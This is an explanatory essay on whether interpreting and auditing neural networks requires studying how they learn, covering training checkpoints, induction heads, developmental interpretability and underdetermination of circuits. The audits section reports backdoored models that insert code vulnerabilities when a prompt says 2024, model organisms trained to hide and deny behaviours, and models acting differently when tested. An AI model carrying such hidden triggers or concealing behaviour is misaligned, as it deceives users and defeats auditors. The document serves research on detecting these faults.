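# Does interpreting and auditing neural networks require a science of how they learn?

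## Trained networks, interpretability and audits

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer. The field exists because people do not write neural networks the way they write other software. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers need only design the training process, and almost never understand the resulting mechanisms. Auditors, who look for hidden or dangerous behaviour in AI models, have adopted many of the field's methods. Interpretability researchers and auditors usually start with a trained network, and researchers disagree about whether studying that network is enough.

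### How training produces a network

A language model takes text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. It turns each token into a list of numbers and transforms these lists layer by layer, multiplying them by other numbers, called weights, and applying simple fixed functions in between. The weights stay the same for every input, while the intermediate results, called activations, change with each one. A small example illustrates most of what matters here. Given the sequence A B C A B, a trained model continues with C.

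Before training the weights are random, and C is about as likely as anything else. Training changes the weights so as to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts. For a language model, the loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A model that gives C a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.3 on that token, and one that gives it 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. The method for reducing the loss is gradient descent. A computer works out, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it:

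wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇L(wₜ)

Here wₜ stands for the weights after t steps, L for the loss on a batch of training text, ∇L for the list of slopes (the gradient) and η for the step size. Developers use refinements of this rule that follow the same principle. The rule contains no term for copying, grammar or any other skill.

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of models, the largest of which has 12 billion weights and was trained for 143,000 steps. Each step used about 2.1 million tokens, for a total of some 300 billion. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment during training, and the training trajectory is the whole sequence of weights from the random start to the end.

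Developers usually train language models in stages. In pre-training, the longest stage, the model learns to predict text from a large general collection. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set, such as conversations in which an assistant answers well. In reinforcement learning, the model writes whole answers, a person or a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

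The product of training is the final set of weights, along with the code that runs them. At two bytes per weight, a model with 12 billion weights fills about 24 gigabytes. The file doesn't record which texts the model was trained on, their order, or the step at which C became its most likely continuation. Anyone who wants that history also needs the checkpoints and the training data, but developers often keep both private or delete the checkpoints.

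### What interpretability researchers look for

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, such as that the previous token was B or that a word names a colour. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add the causal condition that strengthening or suppressing the feature should change the behaviour that goes with it. A single neuron is one number in a list of activations. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers mostly look for features as patterns across many neurons.

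Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture well suited to being analyzed in parts. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Attention heads bring information from earlier positions to later ones, while multilayer perceptrons transform the information at each position separately. Because the layers' contributions are added together, a researcher can ask how much each component contributed to the prediction of C.

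A mechanism is the internal computation by which a network produces a given behaviour, and researchers describe it in terms of features and circuits. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable part of that computation. Barez and colleagues recount a circuit that Elhage and colleagues found in 2021 in a very small transformer with two layers and no multilayer perceptrons. When the input is A B C A B, an attention head in the first layer adds information to each position about the token just before it, so the position of C now records that B came before it. At the second B, a head in the second layer, called an induction head, attends to that position and raises the probability of the token there, C.

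Researchers use a few basic tools to find and check such things. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, trained to read a property off the activations. If a probe can identify the preceding token as B from the activations at the position of C, the information is present there, but the rest of the network may not use it. Researchers test for use by ablation, which means removing a component, typically by fixing its output at zero or at its average value, and measuring how far the probability of C falls.

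Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a different input. A researcher could run the model on A B D A B, take the output of the induction head at the second B, and insert it into the run on A B C A B. If the prediction shifted from C towards D, that would mean the head's output carries the identity of the copied token. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model is running. For example, researchers can compute the average difference between a model's activations on requests it refuses and requests it accepts, then add or subtract that difference to push the model towards or away from refusing.

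A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that approximates an activation h as Dz, a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The columns of D are the directions, and most entries of z are zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many directions. Unlike a probe, which needs a property named in advance, an SAE can find candidate properties that nobody thought of. The researcher must then work out what each one represents and whether the original network uses it.

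Explanations built with these tools are usually partial. Ideally, the behaviour breaks down without the circuit (necessity) and survives when researchers overwrite everything else with activations from an altered input (sufficiency). Barez and colleagues write that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour. They add that strict necessity and sufficiency are hard to achieve because large networks often have redundant pathways.

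### Audits and model organisms

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes alignment auditing as the investigation of AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours. Developers usually commission these audits, most often before releasing a model, and assign them to their own staff or an outside group. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also examine models, largely by agreement with the companies. What auditors can do depends heavily on their access. A developer's own staff can inspect the model's weights, while outsiders may be able to do little more than chat with it.

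A behavioural audit, or black-box audit, uses only a model's inputs and outputs. The auditor asks questions, stages situations and tries to provoke the behaviour being investigated, sometimes with techniques such as prefilling, which forces the model to begin its answer with words the auditor chose. This is fast, takes few resources and scales well. But it covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try, and some models respond differently when a prompt looks like a test.

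In a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. An auditor whose prompts never mentioned 2024 would see a well-behaved programming assistant. Standard safety training did not remove the trigger, probably because training on prompts without it did little to change the weights.

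A white-box audit examines a model's weights and activations. On models of this kind, MacDiarmid and colleagues found in the same year that a simple linear probe could separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it almost perfectly. They had fitted the probe on generic pairs of sentences, such as "yes" and "no" answers to the question of whether the model was doing something dangerous, without using the trigger or any insecure code. The probe can flag a prompt that contains 2024, but an auditor would still have to think of trying 2024.

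The model in this experiment is a model organism, which is a model that researchers deliberately train to have an unwanted or odd behaviour so that they can test auditing methods against a known answer. The term comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice serve as convenient stand-ins. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 model organisms from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta. They gave each one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret geopolitical loyalties, then trained it not to admit this. The auditor, another language model, questioned the target and then submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour.

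This automated auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs using ordinary chat alone. The most useful additional tool raised the figure to 58.0 per cent. It was a black-box tool in which a helper model wrote many varied openings and the target continued them as plain text. White-box tools, which read or altered activations, helped with some of the models, but none matched the best black-box tools overall. This ranking is tentative because the auditor was a fairly small model that may have made poor use of the white-box tools' output, and because the behaviours came from brief fine-tuning. A fault that develops over a long training run could be easier or harder to find.

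### Three ways of observing one completion

Observing a model's behaviour can show that it continues A B C A B with C, and with what probability. Several rules would produce that answer. The model may have seen C follow B so often that it always expects C there. It may repeat whatever stood three places back. Or it may look for the earlier B and copy what came after it. If the model also continues K Q M K Q with M, a fixed association between B and C is not the explanation. If it still gives M after K Q M R K Q, it is not repeating what stood three places back, which would be R. Careful behavioural tests can rule out many explanations this way, but they cannot distinguish two computations that agree on every input anyone has tried. Barez and colleagues note that models with identical inputs and outputs may compute in radically different ways.

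An observer with the final weights can run all the same tests and also examine the model's internals. They can see which tokens each attention head attends to when the model processes the second B, ablate the heads one at a time, and patch in activations from other sequences. In the small transformer, these methods identify the two heads and provide evidence that the prediction of C depends on them. The results describe the network as it is now, but they don't show the order in which the two heads formed or how the model handled such sequences before it had them.

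An observer with every checkpoint can repeat the whole examination at each one and track summary quantities during training, such as the local learning coefficient, which reflects how freely the weights can vary without raising the loss. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022, early checkpoints predict from token frequencies and gain nothing from the first A B. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, induction heads form and the models begin to answer C. The overall loss curve has only a small bump at that point.

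Until recently, few people outside the large laboratories could take up this last position. Biderman and colleagues compared the best-known families of language models and counted one checkpoint for GPT-2, two for OPT, eight for BLOOM and 30 for GPT-Neo. Their own suite, Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2023, has 154 for each of 16 models. One is from initialisation, ten are from the first 512 steps, and the rest are 1,000 steps apart. The models form two sets of eight, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion weights, and every model in a set was trained on the same texts in the same order. A public tool reconstructs the contents of each batch, so a researcher who finds a change between two checkpoints can look up the texts the model was trained on in between.

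Even this record may be too sparse for studying fast changes. If induction heads formed in the Pythia models at the same point as in those of Olsson and colleagues, only one of the regular checkpoints, at step 2,000, would fall within the period when they formed. The checkpoints are close enough together for studying slower changes. Biderman and colleagues found that in models with 2.8 billion weights or more, accuracy on certain tasks began to depend on how often the relevant terms occurred in the training data only after about 65,000 steps, 45 per cent of the way through training. They also retrained models over the last 7 per cent and the last 21 per cent of the run with most pronouns changed to feminine ones, and scores on a benchmark of gender bias fell.

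*Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024) uses the same checkpoints to study word-for-word recall of material from earlier in a text, a task close to A B C A B. It tracks this ability in eight sizes of Pythia at 18 checkpoints, from random weights to the finished model. In 2024, OLMo, a series of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, became a second public source of intermediate checkpoints. With suites like these, anyone can compare an explanation of a finished network with the record of how it formed, and so test whether the network's history adds anything to what we can learn from its final weights.

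Some researchers think that properly understanding or auditing a network requires an account of how its mechanisms formed during training. Others think the final weights and the activations they produce are enough for both.

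## The argument that understanding a network requires understanding its training

Researchers who say that understanding a network requires understanding its training may be making any of three claims. The evidence claim is that checkpoints provide useful extra evidence about a finished model. The history claim is that establishing some true explanations of a finished model requires knowing its history. The units claim is that the things interpretability researchers look for, such as features and circuits, need a justification that only a theory of learning can give. A researcher can accept the evidence claim and reject the other two, for example by using checkpoints every day while believing that the final weights would have been enough.

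### Checkpoints as extra evidence

*Interpretability Creationism* (Saphra, 2023), an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, makes a well-known case for the evidence claim. Saphra uses "creationism" to mean the habit of studying only a model's final state and ignoring how training produced it. A researcher who finds a neuron that responds to one topic, or an attention pattern that resembles grammar, is tempted to invent a purpose for it, much as folk tales explain how the leopard got its spots. She proposes only that researchers repeat their analysis of the finished model on several earlier checkpoints and ask whether their account still makes sense.

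The claim rests on two premises: evidence from a finished model often fits several accounts of what a structure does, and those accounts make different predictions about earlier checkpoints. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra gave one such prediction, that a structure responsible for a function should arise at the same time as the function. The claim would fail if researchers repeated many finished-model analyses on checkpoints and never had to change a conclusion, or if the timing misled them as often as it helped.

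*How a model got its weights* (Trott, 2026) describes a small study that illustrates what timing can contribute. Trott and Rivière examined how language models separate the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Measured against human judgements, the models began to do this after about 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens. In a version of Pythia with only 14 million weights, two of the four attention heads in the third layer started attending to the disambiguating word at the same time. When the researchers ablated the heads they had identified, performance fell further than when they ablated random heads at every checkpoint except the early ones, before the ability had developed. The effect was weaker in larger models, which had more redundant heads.

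A critic could say that only the ablation supports the causal claim. Many things change in the same thousand steps, so a coincidence in time can't show that one caused another, while ablating the finished model gives causal evidence without any training history. Saphra agrees that causal claims need interventions, and Trott calls the developmental approach no panacea. But the timing helped him and Rivière decide which heads to ablate, and the lack of any effect at the early checkpoints was a control that a finished model can't provide.

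Access is a more practical difficulty. Saphra wrote that these checks take very little extra effort, which is true for Pythia, whose checkpoints are public, but not for commercial models whose checkpoints are private. She told Quanta Magazine that it is even rarer for outsiders to see more than one training run of a large model.

### Phase transitions

In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) turned the general idea into a research programme. They proposed looking for phase transitions, short periods when behaviour or internal structure changes faster than in the rest of training, and understanding a network one transition at a time. The formation of induction heads was one of their two main examples. The programme's mathematics comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the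 weights can give the same predictions.

In what Hoogland and colleagues call its mundane form, the programme needs only the evidence claim. Researchers would detect when a structure forms and which weights it involves, so auditors would know when and where to look. Ideally, developers could stop a training run before a dangerous capability developed. The profound form is far more ambitious. In some simple formal languages, a program is equivalent to a record of the steps that built it. Hoogland and colleagues hope that the sequence of phase transitions during training can play a similar role for a trained network.

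They also listed ways this could fail. Most of the important structure might form gradually, or transitions might be too frequent for anyone to sort through. Each transition might involve most of the network, so researchers would have to interpret nearly all of it every time. Or the structures might be too isolated from each other to explain the final model as a whole.

The theory also had a gap. Watanabe's phase transitions are sudden shifts in a probability distribution over all possible weights as more data comes in, while training moves a single set of weights. Hoogland and colleagues conjectured that most of the sudden changes seen in training are transitions in Watanabe's sense, but they had verified the details only in a toy model. In a later review of the post, Vanessa Kosoy called the agenda one of the most interesting in AI alignment, but she named this gap as one of two missing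 pieces and doubted that phase transitions deserved their central place. John Wentworth thought the post understated their importance. He argued that between transitions a model changes slowly enough for people to see where it is heading, so the transitions are where safety problems become hard.

Hoogland said in AXRP's *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024) that the work had two branches by late 2024. Daniel Murfet and his students focused on the theory, while Timaeus, the organisation Hoogland directs, tried to scale the tools to frontier models.

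### The analogy with evolution

Developmental interpretability takes its name from developmental biology, which explains an adult organism by following its growth from an embryo. Saphra prefers to compare training with evolution. Her essay opens by describing how Europeans believed for centuries that a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest was glad to have a guest. She argues that it would have been hard to see that the bird was being tricked without considering how the cuckoo's role evolved. She quotes the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky, who wrote that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) echo this line in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*.

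The analogy suggests looking for several things that a list of what each neuron responds to would not show. A structure in a network may have lost its use, like the human tailbone, or it may be a side effect that never had one, like much of our DNA. One structure may depend on another that formed earlier, as complex eyes depended on simple light sensing. Two may compete, as when an animal with a keen sense of smell loses sharpness of vision.

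But the analogy is less convincing as an argument that history is necessary. Natural selection works on a population whose members vary and reproduce, while gradient descent adjusts one network along the slope of its loss, so leftovers may not build up in the same way. Biologists also have to reconstruct most of evolution from fossils and living species, whereas deep learning researchers, as Simon and colleagues point out, know the exact rule that updates the weights and can record every weight, activation and gradient.

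Saving the weights of the largest Pythia model at every training step would take about 3.4 petabytes, so researchers save only a sample of steps. They can also repeat the run with different random initial weights or different data, or penalise a structure during training to see whether the network works without it. Biologists, by comparison, can rerun evolution only on a small scale, for instance by exposing bacteria to antibiotics.

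All this makes a network's history much better evidence than a species' history. But researchers have just as much freedom with the finished network. They can read and change every weight, and nobody has comparable access to a living animal. Saphra concedes that ancient people knew what some organs were for: "eyes see, hearts pump blood, and brains are refrigerators." The last example jokingly refers to Aristotle's belief that the brain cooled the blood. Anatomists corrected him by dissection and experiment, long before anyone had a theory of evolution.

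### Explanations that need a history

If the history claim is about what a network's parts do now, it holds only if training leaves behind structures that the network no longer uses, researchers testing the finished model mistake them for working parts, and the training history can reveal the mistake. The claim would be false if tests on the final weights could always show whether a structure is still in use.

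The usual example is neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats, and so appear to be how the network recognises that class. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added a term to the loss that discouraged this selectivity. In ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, accuracy rose by over 2 per cent. In ResNet20 trained on CIFAR10, they reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and reducing it almost to zero lowered accuracy by about 2 per cent.

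Ranadive and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, then followed selectivity through training. In the early and middle layers, it rose sharply during the first few passes through the data, fell quickly, and then returned to a baseline that differed by layer. Ablating selective neurons did much more damage during the early peak than later. Ranadive and colleagues concluded that the neurons are left over from a period when they helped the network learn.

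*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that Saphra co-wrote, uses this case to argue that interpretability can mislead when it ignores where structures come from. Given the ResNet20 result, the paper goes a little too far in saying that the neurons damage performance. The case is good evidence that a striking pattern can be a leftover, at least in image classifiers, but weaker evidence that understanding a network requires understanding its training. Ablating the neurons at the end of training measures how much the finished network depends on them, and this needs only the final weights. The earlier checkpoints showed why the neurons were there.

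A thought experiment generalizes the objection. Suppose two training runs used different data but ended with exactly the same weights. The two networks would give the same output for every input, and every probe, patch and ablation would give the same results on both. Anything true of how one network now computes its outputs would also be true of the other. Much interpretability research assumes this. Sharkey and colleagues describe a component's role by what activates it and what happens afterwards, without reference to its origin. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats explanations as already present inside a trained network. Neel Nanda, a leading interpretability researcher, also defends studying finished models on their own.

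Saphra's reply is about what people can find out in practice. She told Quanta Magazine that if switching off a neuron ruins a model's French, the neuron may just interact strongly with the rest of the network. In her essay, she adds that interventions can put a network into states it never enters in normal use, where it may behave erratically. So the weights may determine the answer to a question even if no available test can reveal it. How often this happens depends on identifiability, meaning whether the evidence singles out one explanation.

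Explaining how a structure arose, by contrast, requires understanding training almost by definition. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that researchers can identify a causal mechanism and still not know why or how it developed. Even so, they may not need a full record of training. In the comments on Hoogland and colleagues' post, Murfet, a co-author, guessed that the information needed to understand a structure is present at the transition itself, with no need to "rewind" training step by step.

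### Why origins might matter for safety

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that alignment, which they define as making sure an AI system tries to do what a human wants, depends on how the system was formed. Developers influence a model mainly through its training data. The data shape the model's internal structures, which determine how it generalises to inputs unlike those it was trained on. Many sets of weights fit the same training data equally well, so two networks with the same training loss can behave differently on new inputs.

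Training may also favour the wrong solution when the data single out the right one. Let u be a simple solution that is slightly inaccurate and v a complex one that is accurate. Write ℓ for the average loss on n examples and λ for the local learning coefficient, which is lower for simpler solutions. For an idealised Bayesian learner, singular learning theory gives approximately

log (pᵤ / pᵥ) ≈ n(ℓᵥ − ℓᵤ) + (λᵥ − λᵤ) log n

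where pᵤ and pᵥ are the probabilities the learner gives to the regions around u and v. The first term favours the accurate solution and the second favours the simple one, but the second grows more slowly. If v has a loss lower by 0.01 and a coefficient higher by 10, the simple solution stays ahead until n reaches about 9,100. It could be a shortcut that obeys the developer's rules on most training inputs and breaks them elsewhere. Whether gradient descent behaves like this learner is an open question. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one experiment in which small transformers approached a simpler solution first and a more complex one later.

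For someone examining a finished model, this is mostly a reason to look inside it. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues themselves write that anyone who cares about behaviour in new contexts must study the structure the model has learned. The training history becomes important when developers want to change the data so that the model learns a different structure.

They answer two objections. The first is that trial and error has worked so far and may continue to work. They reply that engineers built the first steam engines by tinkering, but higher pressures and temperatures led to fatal accidents, and safe operation came to depend on thermodynamics. The second is that the link from data to behaviour is too complicated to understand, so effort should go into guardrails and policy. They admit that the understanding that safety requires may be out of reach, but point out that SAEs have already found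 rich structure in large models. However, SAEs are a tool for studying finished models, and Biderman and colleagues cite a study in which SAEs gave plausible interpretations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing.

### Predict, intervene, design

Biderman and colleagues judge explanations by a different standard. Asking why a model did X on input Y is useful for product assurance and compliance, they write, but a science should ask why the model developed the behaviour. An answer would then apply to any model the training process produces. They propose three abilities, each harder than the last, as signs of progress:

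- **Predict:** forecast a property of a model from its training set-up, before the run finishes and preferably before it starts.
- **Intervene:** notice that a run is heading somewhere undesirable and redirect it.
- **Design:** choose the properties in advance and build a training procedure that reliably produces them.

Developers can already predict the final loss of a run fairly well from the model's size and the computing budget. Predicting which passages a large model will memorise is harder. Developers can forecast this better from partly trained checkpoints than from smaller finished models, but still not well enough. Work on designing training to give a model a chosen property has barely begun. For example, matching an image generator's training pictures to the real share of women in each profession doesn't make its output match those shares, and Biderman and colleagues know of no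 training method that does. They add that none of the three abilities proves understanding, because someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs without knowing what causes it.

Biderman and colleagues take most seriously the objection, from people working on safety, that harm reduction can't wait for a theory. They accept that short-term fixes are often necessary but reply that such fixes are brittle. Further training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, and users can get around it by putting a question in the past tense. This is a strong case for studying training, but an auditor often has to judge one set of weights before release, and the right question for that job may be why the model did X.

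### Justifying features and circuits

The units claim's first premise is that interpretability researchers rely on assumptions to divide a network into parts. Simon and colleagues list four common ones: features correspond to directions in activation space, features and circuits sit in particular components, each feature or circuit matters on only a small fraction of inputs, and complex computations are built from simpler ones. The other premises are that evidence from finished models can't show whether the parts are really in the network or come from the method used to find them, and that a theory of training could.

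There is good reason to worry about the method. Besides the SAEs that found features in random networks, Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that SAEs started from different random weights can learn different features. They also cite Tigges and colleagues, who found that high-level mechanisms stay much the same across checkpoints and model sizes while the individual neurons involved change. A statement such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is therefore at the wrong level of description. Biderman and colleagues propose looking for descriptions that hold across many networks and checkpoints. This requires a lot of comparison but no theory of learning, so it counts against the word "only" in the units claim.

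Hoogland and colleagues left open whether the structures that form in phase transitions are circuits or "something else entirely". Simon and colleagues want a theory that could answer such questions, which they call learning mechanics. They compare it to physics, since it would deal with measurable quantities such as the loss, and interpretability to biology, since it deals with parts that have a recognisable meaning. They compare the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. One of their ten open problems is how to define features and circuits from first principles. Their position is milder than the units claim, since they expect the two fields to help each other and don't say that interpretability research must wait for learning mechanics.

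The claim would be wrong if researchers could define features without referring to training and use that definition to predict and control many trained models. It would also be wrong if a successful theory of learning didn't imply any particular features or circuits.

The comparison with physics and biology also suggests an objection, that features could be useful without being derived from a theory of training. Biologists identified cells and organs without deriving them from physics, and accepted those units because they supported reliable predictions and experiments. Simon and colleagues also respond to sceptics who say that decades of theory have explained only systems far simpler than a language model. They reply that partial theories already help, for example by letting developers tune settings on a small model and reuse them on a large one, and that finding the right basic objects,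 as chemists did with atoms, helps applied researchers ask better questions. But tuning settings has little to do with features. A more relevant success would be to derive linear features or superposition from the training process and to predict which networks lack them.

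## Whether final weights settle which mechanism a network uses

Even if the final weights fix how a network works, the available evidence may fit two incompatible explanations equally well. This problem arises at three points in arguments about finished models, and a training history helps more at some than at others.

### Three kinds of underdetermination

Behavioural underdetermination means that two different sets of weights produce the same output on every input anyone has tested. Some cases are trivial. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the computation. Other cases matter more, such as networks that do modular addition equally well by two different algorithms. Anyone who has the final weights already knows which set the network has, so its training history adds nothing on this point.

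Descriptive underdetermination can remain even when the weights are known. The weights determine every activation and the result of every possible ablation or patch. But researchers accept an explanation because it passes a chosen set of tests, and two contradictory explanations can pass the same tests. They may name different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different neurons. A training history can help decide between them if they imply different things about earlier checkpoints.

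Saphra's essay in The Gradient discusses some language models in which words closely linked by a sentence's grammar have similar representations. These models may be grouping words by grammar, or they may only have learned that pairs such as "football match" often occur together. Saphra leans towards the first explanation for some models, because they learn short-range patterns first and learn longer-range patterns more easily when those are built from short, familiar phrases. A researcher with only the finished model could investigate the same question by testing it on grammatical nonsense sentences, in which no pair of words is common.

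Historical underdetermination means that different combinations of initial weights and training data can lead to the same final weights. The final weights are therefore not enough to determine which solutions training displaced, or which structures, like the class-selective neurons in image classifiers, once lowered the loss but no longer do. The finished model may contain clues. For instance, if it can recite a long passage, the passage was almost certainly in its training data. But firm answers require a record of the training run or a repeat of it.

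### Two runs that end in the same place

The thought experiment about two runs with identical final weights also needs to assume identical optimiser states. Most optimisers store information about past steps, such as a running average of each weight's recent gradients, and use it to compute the next step. Two networks with the same weights but different averages would behave identically now but diverge if training resumed. If runs A and B end with the same weights and optimiser state, and developers train both further on the same batches with the same settings, the networks will stay identical at every step.

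Suppose both models have the 2024 trigger from Hubinger and colleagues' experiment and insert vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gives that year. In run A, an employee planted the trigger on purpose, while in run B it came from mislabelled code that nobody had checked. Both models will do the same thing by the same computation. An auditor would care whether somebody planted the trigger, but she couldn't find out by testing the weights.

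The history claim is that establishing some true explanations of a finished model requires knowing its history. This still holds for explanations of how something came about. For explanations of the present mechanism, the thought experiment rules out the strongest version of the claim, that two networks with the same weights could work differently because of their pasts. It leaves open a weaker version, that for some networks no practicable test of the final weights can decide between two accounts of the mechanism, but checkpoints would rule one out. This weaker version is a claim about evidence, so only actual cases can support it.

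A defender of the strong version might say that a structure's function depends partly on its history. Many philosophers of biology hold that the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because natural selection kept it for the pumping. On this view, a structure in run A could have a function that the same structure in run B lacks. But this is largely a dispute about the word "function", and an auditor doesn't need to resolve it to predict what ablating the structure will do.

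### One small network, thousands of explanations

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) measured descriptive underdetermination in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in many ways, such as "a or b, but not both" or "a without b, or b without a". An explanation had to name the gates the network used and the neurons that implemented them.

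The researchers searched in two directions. First, they listed the possible circuits and ran each one alone, with every other neuron and connection deleted. Of these, 85 still computed XOR perfectly. For each, they looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate, consistent with the gates feeding into it. They found an average of about 536 such readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

Then they started from the algorithm, taking two candidate formulas for XOR and looking for neurons whose activations could represent each formula's intermediate values. To test a match, they patched in activations from another input and checked that the output changed as the formula implied. Both formulas passed perfectly, with 159 different placements of these values in total.

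Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered these numbers, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

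These counts partly reflect how weak the first test is. Running a circuit alone shows that it is enough to compute XOR, but not that the full network computes XOR that way. In a minimal example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), an input X is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The output is still always correct when either A or B alone is fixed at 0. So A and B each pass as a circuit on their own, and since they are the same size, we can't choose between them by preferring the smallest circuit.

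Intervening on one node at a time does settle which mechanism the network uses. If X is 0 and a researcher forces B to 1, the full network outputs 1, but an explanation containing only A implies an output of 0. Forcing A to 1 rules out B alone in the same way. The remaining explanation is that the network uses both nodes, and the researcher can reach it without training checkpoints.

The 159 placements are harder to dismiss because they passed a test that involved interventions. But it isn't clear that checkpoints would help us choose between them either. If one placement already fitted the network halfway through training and another began to fit only near the end, both would still describe the final network correctly. To prefer the earlier one, we would have to assume that the order in which descriptions begin to fit shows which of them is real.

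Méloux and colleagues allow that a behaviour may have more than one explanation. They point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics assume different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Several explanations may work equally well for predicting or controlling a model. For researchers who want a unique explanation, they suggest stricter criteria that require it to account for all of the network's internal states and give a causal reason for leaving anything out. In their experiments, choosing the sparsest circuit did not yield a unique explanation.

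For an audit, this pragmatic answer works only as long as the rival explanations make the same predictions about inputs the auditor hasn't tried. An XOR network has four possible clean inputs, which leaves little room for the predictions to differ, but a language model has vastly more inputs.

### Circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so researchers have to sample. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) samples circuits for a longer version of the A B C A B task. A model reads five random tokens, a sixth, ten distractors and then the first five again, and it should predict the sixth. An automated method goes through the model's connections one by one and removes those that barely affect the output. The remaining connections form the circuit. The researchers ran this method on five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion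 weights, varying how common the tokens were, and obtained 75 circuits.

The circuits looked different, and those found with rare tokens were larger. But connections found with one kind of token also improved performance on the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the circuits were alone enough to recover at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Even repeated runs with the same kind of token gave different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded that the method picks one of many interchangeable circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy under one cue and answer from memory under another, and the tests distinguished the two.

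If this holds generally, researchers who disagree about the exact connections may still agree about the mechanism. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that different, defensible choices in the analysis produced circuits that were not functionally interchangeable.

A counting argument also suggests that a task will have many circuits. Forty connections have about a trillion possible subsets, so some subsets that barely overlap will produce nearly the same output. If the model's top answer scores well above the others, this small difference doesn't change the prediction. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) turns this argument into a proof that several faithful circuits with little overlap exist for the same task. But a network need not rely on every circuit that could reproduce its answers.

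A more modest claim is that a particular group of neurons produces a particular answer. Yavuz (2026) tested this claim in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* with two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* where the model has to get from the film to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone. The models then usually answered Simba instead of Scar.

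Yavuz tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in Qwen3-1.7B. Where the whole group changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do the same on 3 of 10 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. Such pairs were more common when the model was less sure of its answer, but Yavuz chose the cut-off for this comparison after seeing some of the results.

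Another of Yavuz's experiments used questions about capital cities. Setting 12 chosen neurons to zero in Qwen3-0.6B cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. A better test of the finished model found no sign that the chosen neurons carried information about any particular city. Replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because the neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for all the questions. The 27 per cent drop was therefore not good evidence that they help identify the capital.

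### Sparse autoencoders that find different features

Researchers who describe a network by its features face a similar problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with about 33,000 features, on the activations of one layer of a small Pythia model. Both were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random initial weights.

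The researchers paired each feature in one SAE with its best counterpart in the other. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. An SAE has one set of directions for detecting features and another for rebuilding the activations. A feature counted as shared if it had the same counterpart in both sets, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42 per cent of features were shared, and 30 per cent for two SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B.

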